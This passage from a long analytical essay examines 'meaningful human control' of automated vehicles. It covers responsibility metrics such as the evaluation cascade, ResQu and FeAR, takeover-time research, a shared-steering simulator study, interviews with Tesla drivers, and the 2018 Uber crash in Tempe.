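However, a reason's distance on the scale does not determine its importance. Suppose the driver is rushing a badly bleeding passenger to hospital. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) point out in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* that human drivers may sometimes break traffic rules out of necessity, if the breach is proportionate and they can justify it afterwards. The wish to save this passenger is a near reason, but it can also be described as the value of saving life, which is more general than any speed limit. Whether the car speeds up depends on which description its designers use, and the scale does not determine which one they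 should choose.

Mecacci and colleagues describe a more elaborate scheme for a zebra crossing, which ranks pedestrians first, then drivers, designers and the road authority. The car gives way to a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully, taking control from the driver if the driver refuses to stop. If a pedestrian stands in the road to hold up traffic, priority passes to the driver, who may honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian. Although drivers and pedestrians are about equally close to the car's behaviour, Mecacci and colleagues put pedestrians first to promote their interests. They acknowledge that this is a normative decision rather than a measurement.

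They also suggest that cars could permit some speeding where safety is less at risk, for the sake of drivers' freedom. A car built on that suggestion might let the late driver do 55, while one built on the 2020 rule would not. Both cars could be under MHC, because the theory is "agnostic", in Mecacci and colleagues' word, about which values should take priority.

### What the theory leaves open

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe MHC as "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". It sets conditions for the relationship between people and a system, and others have to translate those conditions into tasks and roles. This is tolerable during design, but once a vehicle is in service, somebody must know who may stop the fleet, how quickly, and on what evidence. In the earlier example of the remote assistant with the frozen video, the theory implies that assistants need a reliable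 picture of the road. It does not determine whether two reports of freezing video in one evening are enough reason to take the cars off the street.

The theory also does not specify which people and which reasons are relevant. The 2018 definition requires only that the people be human, so they may be designers, programmers, legislators or anyone else involved. A design team has months to debate whose reasons to include, but a car in service may face a firefighter waving it back, a passenger who wants to get out and a dispatcher who wants the lane clear, all within a minute. If nobody has decided in advance whose reasons count, the remote assistant has to decide on the spot, or the software's defaults determine whose reasons prevail.

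Recent researchers have had to make this choice themselves. *CARE-Drive* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI models respond to human reasons in driving decisions, describes earlier systems whose designers explicitly defined the relevant people and reasons. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) acknowledges that control may be spread across government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver, but covers only the driver. Suryana's *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) still includes mechanisms for identifying the relevant people in its list of what designers need.

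The theory also does not require the people whose reasons a vehicle tracks to understand how it works. A car could respond to its operating company's wish to keep the streets clear, while only an engineer in another city knows how the software behaves after a collision. Tracking and tracing could then both hold even though the managers pressing for quick departures do not know about the danger.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues say the theory does not cover how much control someone needs before they are responsible, or how much responsibility they then have. In their view, the answers depend on further philosophical, cultural and social considerations.

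*Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) describes an imagined truck platoon that shows why this matters. In a platoon, trucks automatically follow a lead truck at a gap of about 0.3 seconds, which is too short for a human to react. The lead driver, John, has had bad experiences with the signposted motorway exit, so he decides to take the next one and tells nobody. A few of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others follow John and get stuck in a provincial town, and the head of the company fires everyone who arrives late.

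The trucks that stayed in line tracked John's private reason rather than their own drivers' plan to arrive on time, so John seems to bear most of the responsibility. But the drivers behind him could have taken the wheel, as some of their colleagues did. The theory does not determine how responsible this makes them, if at all. Their employer needs an answer because he has to decide whom to fire. Researchers have begun to score how far each person meets the tracing condition, but these scores do not yet determine each person's share of the blame.

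### Which reasons should the vehicle track?

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that "reason", a central term in the theory, can mean two things. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In one of his examples, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one.

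Much of the work on MHC had treated reasons as motivating. Calvert and colleagues, for instance, used the word for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, such as an intention or a plan. Veluwenkamp objects that this disconnects MHC from its foundation in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Their theory excuses a drug addict who acts on a motivating reason, an overwhelming craving, because he cannot act on his normative reasons to quit. If MHC's plausibility comes from their theory, it has to track normative reasons too.

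The assistant with the frozen video believed that the lane was empty and wanted to get the taxi moving. The car tracked this motivating reason, even overriding its own sensor data to do so. It did not track the normative reason to stay stopped, which was that a man was kneeling in the lane.

Veluwenkamp is right that the difference matters. The 2018 account partly allows for it by requiring a system to track facts in the world as well as people's reasons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also held that the unlawful attack met the tracking condition, because the weapon followed the commander's wrong reasons. That verdict is hard to defend if tracking concerns normative reasons.

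Veluwenkamp also objects to using tracking to decide who is responsible. Some defenders of MHC hold that if the vehicle responds to your reasons, you have the kind of control that makes you responsible for it. This works only if reasons belong to particular people, and many moral theories deny that they do. Classical utilitarians, for example, think everyone has the same moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. If the risk to a cyclist gives the car's designer a reason to want the car to leave more room, it gives the passenger and the dispatcher the same reason. We therefore can't tell which of them was in control just from knowing that the car tracked this reason.

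Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Defenders of the theory could reject the moral theories that cause the problem, but many people hold them. They could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but the theory would then need a new foundation. The third option, which he prefers, is to use only tracing to assign responsibility. Tracking would still be a standard for how the vehicle should behave, but responsibility would depend on who understood the system and their role in it.

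This seems the best of the three, and it makes operation more important. What a remote assistant or fleet manager understands depends on their training, what their screens show and whether anyone has told them about the latest update, so engineers cannot settle all of it before the vehicle is released.

Someone must still decide which normative reasons a vehicle should track. A few months before Veluwenkamp's paper appeared, Santoni de Sio and colleagues had already described the choice of relevant people and reasons as mostly "a societal process", which nobody can or should standardise once and for all. Mecacci and colleagues add the democratic argument that if carmakers let their vehicles copy the traffic offences that human drivers commonly commit, they make a decision that belongs to legislators, without public control.

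This is a good answer for speed limits, which lawmakers can debate, publish and change. It does not fully meet Veluwenkamp's objection, because a majority can be as wrong about the facts as Alida was about the rain. It also helps less with decisions that arise during a shift. A parliament is unlikely to vote on how many frozen screens should ground a fleet. Lawmakers could require every operating company to set such a limit in advance, but someone at the company would still have to choose the number and act on it.

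## Measuring control and each party's share

A taxi company may want to know whether its remote assistants really control its cars, and a court may want to know how much a driver contributed to a crash. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Tel Aviv University have tried to measure, or at least grade, both. Some of their methods rate people's capacity to control a system, while others calculate how much someone's actions affected the result.

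### The evaluation cascade

The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. In *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads* (2020), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues applied it as a yes-or-no test to three crashes, two of Teslas with driver assistance switched on and one of an Uber test car. In their view, the drivers should have realised that others might hold them responsible if they failed to step in. But people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation and react slowly, so the drivers probably misjudged both the system and their own ability to rescue it. The designers knew the cars' limits and had published warnings about them, but they seemed not to see themselves as possible targets of blame. Neither group met both halves of the condition, so Calvert and colleagues concluded that there was a gap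 in control.

A yes-or-no test can't show whether better training or a clearer display has narrowed such a gap. The evaluation cascade, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe and credit to Calvert's team, gives a graded answer. An assessor lists the people involved and scores each of them on a six-point scale, where 5 is the best score, for four aspects:

- A: exerting operational control over the vehicle;
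- B: being involved as a human in its operation;
- C: being able to understand and use the system;
- D: being able to understand their moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the assessor keeps only the highest score that anyone achieved. The assessor then works down from A to D, carrying forward the lowest of these scores so far. The score carried forward after D is the result, so a low score on any one aspect limits the result, even if the other scores are high.

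Suppose a driver scores 5, 4, 1 and 4, and an engineer at the carmaker scores 1, 1, 5 and 3. (The scores are invented.)

| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest score | Combined result so far | Driver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: understanding the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| D: understanding responsibility | 4 | 3 | 4 | **4** | **1** |

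Together, the driver and the engineer score 4 out of 5. The driver alone scores 1, and so would the engineer, who scores 1 for operational control. The combined score is high because the engineer's understanding of the car makes up for the driver's lack of it.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues defend taking the highest score by arguing that if one person performs an aspect perfectly, control may already be guaranteed. That is plausible for two pilots in a cockpit, who can talk to each other, but the engineer is not in the car. The engineer's knowledge can help in an emergency only if it has already reached the driver through training, warnings or the car's display, and in that case the driver's own score should be higher than 1.

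The rule also departs from the original theory, in which the same person must have both kinds of understanding. Taking the lower of each person's C and D scores before comparing people could fix this. The driver would then score 1 and the engineer 3, and the combined result would fall from 4 to 3. Like the original theory, the revised rule would not require the responsible person to be the one who steers.

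The repair matters more in other cases. If the drivers in the three crashes had scored 1 for understanding the system and 5 for understanding their responsibility, and the designers had scored 5 and 1, the cascade would record a 5 for both aspects. With the repair, the result would be 1. The published rule could therefore give the highest score to the kind of arrangement in which Calvert and colleagues found a gap.

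Splitting abilities between people doesn't always distort the score. When the team tried the cascade on a dual-mode vehicle, the highest scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, and the final result was 2. Nobody involved did well on either kind of understanding, so one person's strength didn't hide another's weakness.

The scores are subjective, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about them. Because the cascade never adds or averages scores, it avoids relying on the assumption that a 4 is twice as good as a 2, though it does rely on a 4 for understanding the car being comparable to a 4 for moral awareness. An operating company could use the cascade to find the weakest part of its arrangements, but not to decide which of its employees should answer for a crash, because the final score applies to the whole group.

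### Four properties to check

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, took a less numerical approach and identified four properties that engineers would have to build into a system for it to meet the tracking and tracing conditions. One of their examples is an imagined car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, which its maker emphasises in advertisements. The driver must still supervise constantly and take over when a light and a loud sound signal the need, but the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

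One property is an explicit moral operational design domain (ODD). An ordinary ODD covers the conditions in which a car can drive, and a moral one also covers where and how it ought to drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a hammer, which can injure a person but ought to be used only on nails. For the car, the relevant reasons might include avoiding crashes, saving time and giving elderly people more independence. Designers would identify these reasons through interviews and workshops, and could enforce some of the limits in software, such as keeping the car out of certain areas. Because people disagree about morality, the domain's boundary will stay unclear, and humans have to decide when the car may cross it. The description of the imagined car mentions no such domain.

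People and software also need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. A dangerous mismatch arises when the driver believes the car is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge. The imagined car makes this mismatch more likely because its advertisements encourage the driver to relax and its software has no information about whether the driver has.

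The next property concerns ability, authority and responsibility. Drawing on work by the engineer Frank Flemisch and others, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they are unable to perform, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. The driver of the imagined car may take the wheel at any time and so has full authority. But a driver who has stopped following the traffic, or whose skills have faded from lack of practice, may be unable to use that authority. A car that sounds the alarm only at the last second reduces the driver's ability further. Similarly, the remote assistant with the frozen video had the authority to send the taxi forward but could not see what was in front of it.

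Finally, what the system does must be linked in both directions to what people decided. The forward link requires anyone who makes a morally important decision, such as approving a design or putting a car into service, to be aware of their responsibility when they make it. The backward link lets an investigator start from an outcome and find the decisions that led to it, so someone must record those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this demands more than the original tracing condition. The extra demand is worthwhile because even an engineer's perfect understanding is of little use to a crash victim who cannot identify the engineer.

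An assessor who applies the four properties gets a description of a system's strengths and weaknesses, not a score. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each property necessary for meaningful human control, so a system that completely lacks one is not under such control, but they do not claim that the four together are sufficient. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, and they say that deciding how much is enough requires close study of the particular setting. Similarly, one of the propositions Suryana defended with his dissertation is that nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully under meaningful human control".

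This makes the properties more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. The imagined car fails on at least two counts, wherever the pass mark is set. But a manufacturer and a regulator could agree on every fact about a better car and still disagree about whether it passes. Researchers have started to collect data that could narrow such disagreements. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, for example, combines measurements of how people drive with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had.

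### How much difference does the human make?

Having the ability to control a machine is different from influencing what it does. The Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, of Douer and Meyer measures influence, and it needs no judgement about anyone's moral awareness. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of zero. For an outcome with several possible values, each with probability p, the formula is:

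H = −Σ p log₂ p

The human's share of causal responsibility is then:

Share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is what the whole system does, and Y is everything the automation sensed, worked out and chose. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z without any other information, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. In the model, only the human can account for this remaining uncertainty. The human's share is 0 if an observer who knows Y can predict Z exactly, and 1 if knowing Y doesn't help predict Z at all.

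Consider a driverless taxi that stops whenever it is unsure and sends a remote assistant a recommendation, either "go" or "wait". It recommends each half the time. The assistant has the final word and formally makes every decision, but overrules the software only once in 20 cases, equally often in each direction. Before one knows the recommendation, "go" and "wait" are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Afterwards, the remaining uncertainty is:

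H(Z | Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The assistant's share is therefore 29%. It falls to 8% if the assistant overrules the software once in 100 cases, even though the job description is the same.

Douer and Meyer analyzed a more elaborate case, in which an automated weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets and an operator decides whether to fire. The operator's share of responsibility depends largely on sensitivity, meaning how well the operator and the weapon can each tell targets from non-targets. When the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. If they are equally good, the operator's share is 40% to 60%. If they are equally bad, it is 60% to 80%, because poor advice gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

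In this model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it, since the operator makes the same choice given the same information. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading. They warn that as machines become more capable, people could be included only to satisfy regulations, with no real effect on what the machines do.

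The operator's share rises again if the operator and the designers want different things. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% if the operator and designers are similarly cautious, but between 40% and 50% if their thresholds for firing differ by a factor of more than ten. Similarly, a remote assistant who cares far more about pedestrians than the software's designers did would rely less on the software's recommendations, even if it detected pedestrians better than the assistant could.

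ResQu has a serious weakness, which the taxi example brings out when the assistant behaves oddly.

| How the assistant treats the recommendations | Assistant's share |
|---|---|
| Overrules 1 in 100 | 8% |
| Overrules 1 in 20 | 29% |
| Ignores them and tosses a coin | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% |

ResQu assigns full responsibility to an assistant who decides by tossing a coin, because the software's recommendation doesn't help predict the outcome. It assigns none to an assistant who reverses every recommendation, because the recommendation then predicts the outcome perfectly, even though this assistant causes every taxi to do what its software advised against. ResQu measures how unpredictable the human makes the outcome, which is only a rough guide to influence. Such people do not appear in Douer and Meyer's weapon case because they assume a perfectly rational operator who knows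 exactly how good the machine is, whereas real staff get tired, bored and annoyed.

The model also assumes that the system's behaviour stays statistically stable, but a software update can change how often the car's recommendations are right, and an assistant needs a while to notice. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share until it settles, but it may never settle in a fleet with frequent updates. A more serious problem is that the model ignores time, so it cannot distinguish an assistant who has half a minute to look from one who has half a second. The Cruise assistants, for example, connected only after the car had begun to drag the woman.

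### Taking away another driver's options

ResQu divides influence between a person and a machine that work together. Traffic also raises the question of how road users affect each other. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, start from the idea that a driver who leaves others with fewer safe moves is partly responsible for what happens to them. The score for vehicle i's effect on vehicle j is:

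FeAR = (N₀ − N) ÷ N₀

N is the number of moves j could make without a collision, given what i actually does. N₀ is the number j would have had if i had made the expected move, which George and colleagues call the *move de rigueur*. A positive score means that i took options away, or was "assertive". A negative score means that i was "courteous" and gave j more room. The scores run from −1 to 1, and at 1 the other vehicle has no safe move left. (The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator in case N₀ is zero.)

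In the simplest example, two cars stand on a lane divided into squares, with one empty square between them. Each can move up to four squares forwards or backwards where there is room, and the expected move is to stay put. The front car has six safe moves if the rear car stays put, and the rear car has four if the front car stays put.

Now the rear car moves forward one square while the front car reverses one, and they collide. The rear car's move cuts the front car's options from six to five, for a score of (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or 0.17. The front car's move cuts the rear car's options from four to three, for a score of 0.25. Each car removes one option, but the front car scores higher because the rear car had fewer to begin with. Each score describes one car's effect on the other, so the two are not shares of a single total and do not add up to 1.

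The result depends heavily on the expected move. Suppose both cars instead move forward one square, without a collision. George and colleagues calculated the scores under three different norms:

| Expected move for both cars | Rear car's effect on front car | Front car's effect on rear car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.17 (assertive) | −0.25 (courteous) |
| One square forward | 0 | 0 |
| Two squares forward | −0.25 (courteous) | 0.17 (assertive) |

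The cars do the same thing in every row, but the speed at which they should be moving differs. If they should be standing still, the rear car is pushing and the front car is making room. If they should be moving twice as fast, the rear car is holding back and the front car is in the way.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method from movement between squares to the continuous motion of real cars. It treats a move as an acceleration with a certain strength and direction, held for a short time. A computer divides the range of possible accelerations into small patches, discards each patch that could lead to a collision, and adds up the area of the rest. The formula is the same, except that it uses these areas instead of the number of moves.

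In one case described by George and colleagues, a follower accelerates towards a gently braking leader, and the two collide. The expected move is to keep a constant speed and direction. The follower's acceleration removes half of the leader's options, for a score of 0.5, and the leader's braking removes a fifth of the follower's, for a score of 0.2. George and colleagues suggest that such scores could help divide the cost of the damage to each vehicle.

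That suggestion needs care because the formula can't determine which norm is right, and most people would settle the moral question by choosing a norm. Their earlier paper opens with an automated vehicle that brakes hard for a child and is hit from behind. If the norm is constant speed, the vehicle gets a positive score for braking, just as it would if it had braked to annoy the driver behind. If the norm is to brake for children, its score is zero.

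The method handles some situations badly even as a measure of causation. George and colleagues point out that if two vehicles accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them, each of the two scores 0, because if either one had followed the norm, the other would still have hit the vehicle in the middle. That vehicle has no safe move left, but the method attributes this to neither of the others. This is a small example of the problem of many hands, and George and colleagues say that solving it would require a measure of group responsibility.

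Taken literally, the formula would also give the car in the Cruise case a score of 0 for dragging the woman trapped under it, because she would have had no collision-free move even if the car had stayed still. The method ignores everything that happened before the moment under study, including how she came to be under the car.

The measure's most important limit for operational responsibility is that it covers only those physically present on the road. It treats human and automated vehicles alike, which suits mixed traffic. But it can't divide a driverless taxi's score of 0.5 among the developer, the operating company and the remote assistant, because none of them has a position or speed on the road.

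### From causal share to moral share

George and colleagues say that causal responsibility is only one condition for blame, and that someone must also examine what people knew and what motivated them. They suggest using high scores to pick out traffic incidents for experts to investigate. This is a sensible use, because an error would then waste some of an expert's time rather than damage a driver's reputation.

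The taxi with the frozen video shows how much we miss if we know only the causes. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events, which gives each person a score of 1 ÷ (N + 1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action decided the outcome. If the remote assistant had not clicked, the taxi would have stayed where it was, so N is 0 and the assistant scores 1. The shift manager, who could have taken the cars off the road, also scores 1. The developer, whose update let the assistant's answer override the sensors, and the injured man, who could have left his shopping where it fell, get the same score.

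The score leaves out morally relevant facts, such as that the manager knew about the freezing video and the assistant did not. The developer's blame depends on what its engineers had tested and what they should have foreseen. Inferring blame from a causal score requires further premises about knowledge, duty, alternatives and excuses, and these premises usually decide the disputed cases.

Adding them does not produce percentages either. If two managers each knew about the frozen video, and either could have stopped the fleet, neither can claim that the other's inaction makes them only half to blame. Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, unlike compensation, which has to add up to the cost of the injury.

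Douer and Meyer hope that their measure will at least protect people from unfair blame by exposing roles in which a person has a duty but hardly any influence. It can do this, but a low share does not always excuse the person. An assistant whose job provides no independent information has a share of zero and an excuse, since nobody could do better than follow the software. An assistant who has a good view of the road but approves every recommendation without looking also has a share of zero, but is at fault for having no influence.

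Comparing the assistant's actual share with the share a competent and attentive person would have in the same seat can show whether a low share is due to the assistant or to the role. Douer and Meyer's calculations for a perfectly rational operator are a starting point. If the competent person's share would be 30% and the assistant's is 0, the assistant should explain the difference. If it would be only 2%, the role allows almost no contribution, and the company that created the role should explain why it relies on it. But a perfectly rational operator is too high a standard for a person at the end of a long shift, so the comparison needs evidence of what real people can do when they supervise a vehicle that rarely requires intervention.

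## What drivers can do, and what they are blamed for

A driver who supervises automation usually has the authority to take the wheel at any moment. To use it, the driver must notice a problem, decide what to do, and act in time. Experiments, interviews and crash investigations give some evidence of how often drivers can do this and whom others blame when they cannot.

### Why watching is harder than driving

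Ordinary driving holds a person's attention because the car soon drifts out of its lane if they stop steering. A driver supervising an automated system gets no such reminder. People who only monitor a machine react slowly and sometimes incoherently, which Calvert and colleagues attribute to the way human attention works. A lapse in attention is therefore not purely the driver's choice.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called problems like this the "ironies of automation". One, as Suryana explains, is that people become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable. A car that rarely fails may therefore get worse supervision than one that fails every few minutes.

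Researchers often measure takeover time, which runs from a request to intervene until the driver starts to act. A review of this research, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), found no single figure that fits all situations. Across 520 cases in the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another 1,143 cases, from four manufacturers, averaged 1.14 seconds. According to the review, takeover time depends on factors such as the driver's age, what else the driver is doing, the urgency, traffic density and the type of warning.

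After drivers react to a takeover request, they need more time to regain control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* analyses 540 takeovers, in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took more than 21 seconds to regain control after reacting. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 195 metres in the average total of seven seconds.

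These figures all assume that the car warns the driver early enough to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars beyond the limits of their lane-keeping systems. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver with an average takeover time would have responded about two seconds too late.

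A Level 2 car may give the driver no warning. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many interventions at this level follow no request, so there is no signal from which to measure response time. The driver has to detect the failure as well as respond to it. Many drivers do this successfully, especially when they can see a hazard developing, but the design requires them to stay very alert while giving them little to do.

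### Sharing the wheel in a simulator

One possible remedy is to keep the driver's hands involved. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a study from Delft, tested this idea. An earlier version of the study is a chapter of Suryana's dissertation.

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at the university. They wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push against their hands. They could only steer the simulated car, which travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way rural road. They had to repeatedly overtake slower vehicles while other vehicles came towards them.

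The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel together, and the driver feels the automation's steering as a force. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver pushes the wheel hard enough, the automation stops steering, and it gradually resumes after the driver has eased off for more than a second.

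After one manual drive, each participant made eight automated drives, four in each mode, in random order. During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed the rider. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely. After each drive, participants rated their control, responsibility, trust and other impressions from 1 to 10.

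| Measure | Shared steering compared with traded steering | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster by 1.33 standard deviations | Yes |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower by 0.57 standard deviations | Yes |
| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 standard deviations | Yes |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer by 0.35 standard deviations | Yes in the paper, no in the dissertation |
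| "Sufficient control" rating | Higher by 1.03 points | Yes, but exploratory |
| "I understood the car" rating | Higher by 0.85 points | Yes, but exploratory |
| "Working together" rating | Higher by 0.79 points | Yes, but exploratory |
| "Responsible" rating | Higher by 0.28 points | No |

Participants also felt safer and trusted the car more with shared steering. These differences were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not predicted them and treated them as leads for later studies.

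The paper and the dissertation reach different conclusions about the time to collision because they use different standards of evidence. The difference in time to collision has a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this large about 3% of the time. The paper's threshold is 5%, but in the dissertation Suryana lowered it to 0.6% because testing eight predictions at once makes a false positive more likely. The dissertation also concludes that shared steering supports meaningful human control better, whereas the paper offers its results only as preliminary evidence for a way of measuring control.

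The paper's caution is justified. According to the paper, the researchers detected a driver's reaction through a different signal in each mode, so the measurement may account for part of the large difference in reaction time. The participants also met eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving and soon had good reason to expect another, whereas a commuter might go months without one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people correct a car they distrust than of how they supervise one they have come to rely on.

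Felt responsibility was fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly between them, though with only 24 participants this does not prove that the modes have the same effect. The researchers suggest that telling people beforehand that they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even if the system limited their ability to act on it. This matters for the tracing condition because a sentence of instructions may make drivers aware of their responsibility without helping them react faster.

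Drivers' feeling of control was also an unreliable guide to how quickly they had reacted. The researchers had predicted that people who reacted faster would feel more in control, but those who reacted later gave higher ratings. This result is significant in the paper but only exploratory under the dissertation's stricter threshold. One explanation the researchers offer is that a late reaction requires a bigger movement of the wheel, which feels more like driving. If a carmaker asked its customers whether they felt in control, the drivers who had come closest to a crash could therefore give reassuring answers.

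### What Tesla drivers say they do

Interviews with people who use driver assistance every day cover some of what a short experiment leaves out. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, both of which are Level 2 systems despite their names. After quality checks, they analysed 99 transcripts, looking for passages about braking, accelerating, changing lanes and keeping in lane. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want, which is the tracking condition applied to one person.

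| How the driver felt | Car followed the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

The numbers are totals of passages across the four driving tasks. Whenever drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had failed to follow their reasons, but it had also failed to do so in 13 passages where drivers felt safe. One driver felt safe because they always kept a foot on the pedal, ready to override sudden braking. Another thought the car's odd choice of lane was clever because the lane turned out to be faster. Drivers can therefore feel safe because they are ready to intervene or because they trust the car, and the two have very different effects in an emergency.

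The evidence is weaker because the researchers judged both the car's behaviour and the driver's feelings from the same words, and a frightened driver is likely to describe the car's behaviour unfavourably.

In the dissertation, Suryana used interviews with Autopilot and FSD Beta drivers to examine tracing. The drivers generally knew the rules. Thirty-nine mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel, and 13 with one. Nineteen accepted that they had to stay in control and bear responsibility. One expected to "lose in court" after blaming Autopilot for a crash.

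The drivers' behaviour depended on how risky the drive seemed. Many stayed alert with FSD Beta, which they used in towns and trusted less, but relaxed with Autopilot on motorways. One driver no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Some had put weight on the steering wheel so that the car would register hands on it when there were none. Others said that automation made them more attentive, because they could check the mirrors and look further ahead instead of making small steering corrections. Suryana concluded that the two systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control.

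The drivers volunteered through social media, and they may have described themselves as more careful than they are. Even so, their accounts fit the laboratory evidence that vigilance falls as trust rises. Suryana goes further in a proposition defended with the dissertation, claiming that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. "Only" is too strong, since the simulator participants seem to have felt responsible largely because someone had told them they were. But if the proposition is even roughly right, improvements that make a car feel safer also weaken the driver's supervision, which the car's safety depends on.

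Suryana also asked whether a car's data could show that it was under meaningful human control. Steering forces and reaction times can reveal moments when the car is not doing what the driver wants, so they provide evidence about tracking, but they cannot establish tracing. A log may record a force on the wheel, but not whether it came from a watchful driver, a dozing one or a weight, and still less whether the driver understood what the system could do. To find out, an investigator has to look at training, instructions and the driver's own account, and after a crash the driver has good reason to be guarded because they could be blamed.

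### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Calvert and colleagues based their account of the crash on a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's final report, from 2019, revised the timings and examined the company's conduct in much more detail.

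| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises a collision course, and a built-in delay begins |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
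| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez takes the wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | Vasquez brakes |

The software had detected Herzberg in plenty of time but failed to predict where she was going. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

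Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. If the car could no longer avoid a collision when the delay ended, it would only sound a warning and slow down gradually, leaving emergency braking to the safety driver. Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

The NTSB found that a phone distracted Vasquez throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds before impact, then looked up about one second before it. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

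The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its safety drivers weakly and lacking measures against complacency, and it traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Several months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The agency also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona had supervised automated vehicle testing too loosely.

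Criminal law dealt with far fewer of these parties. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

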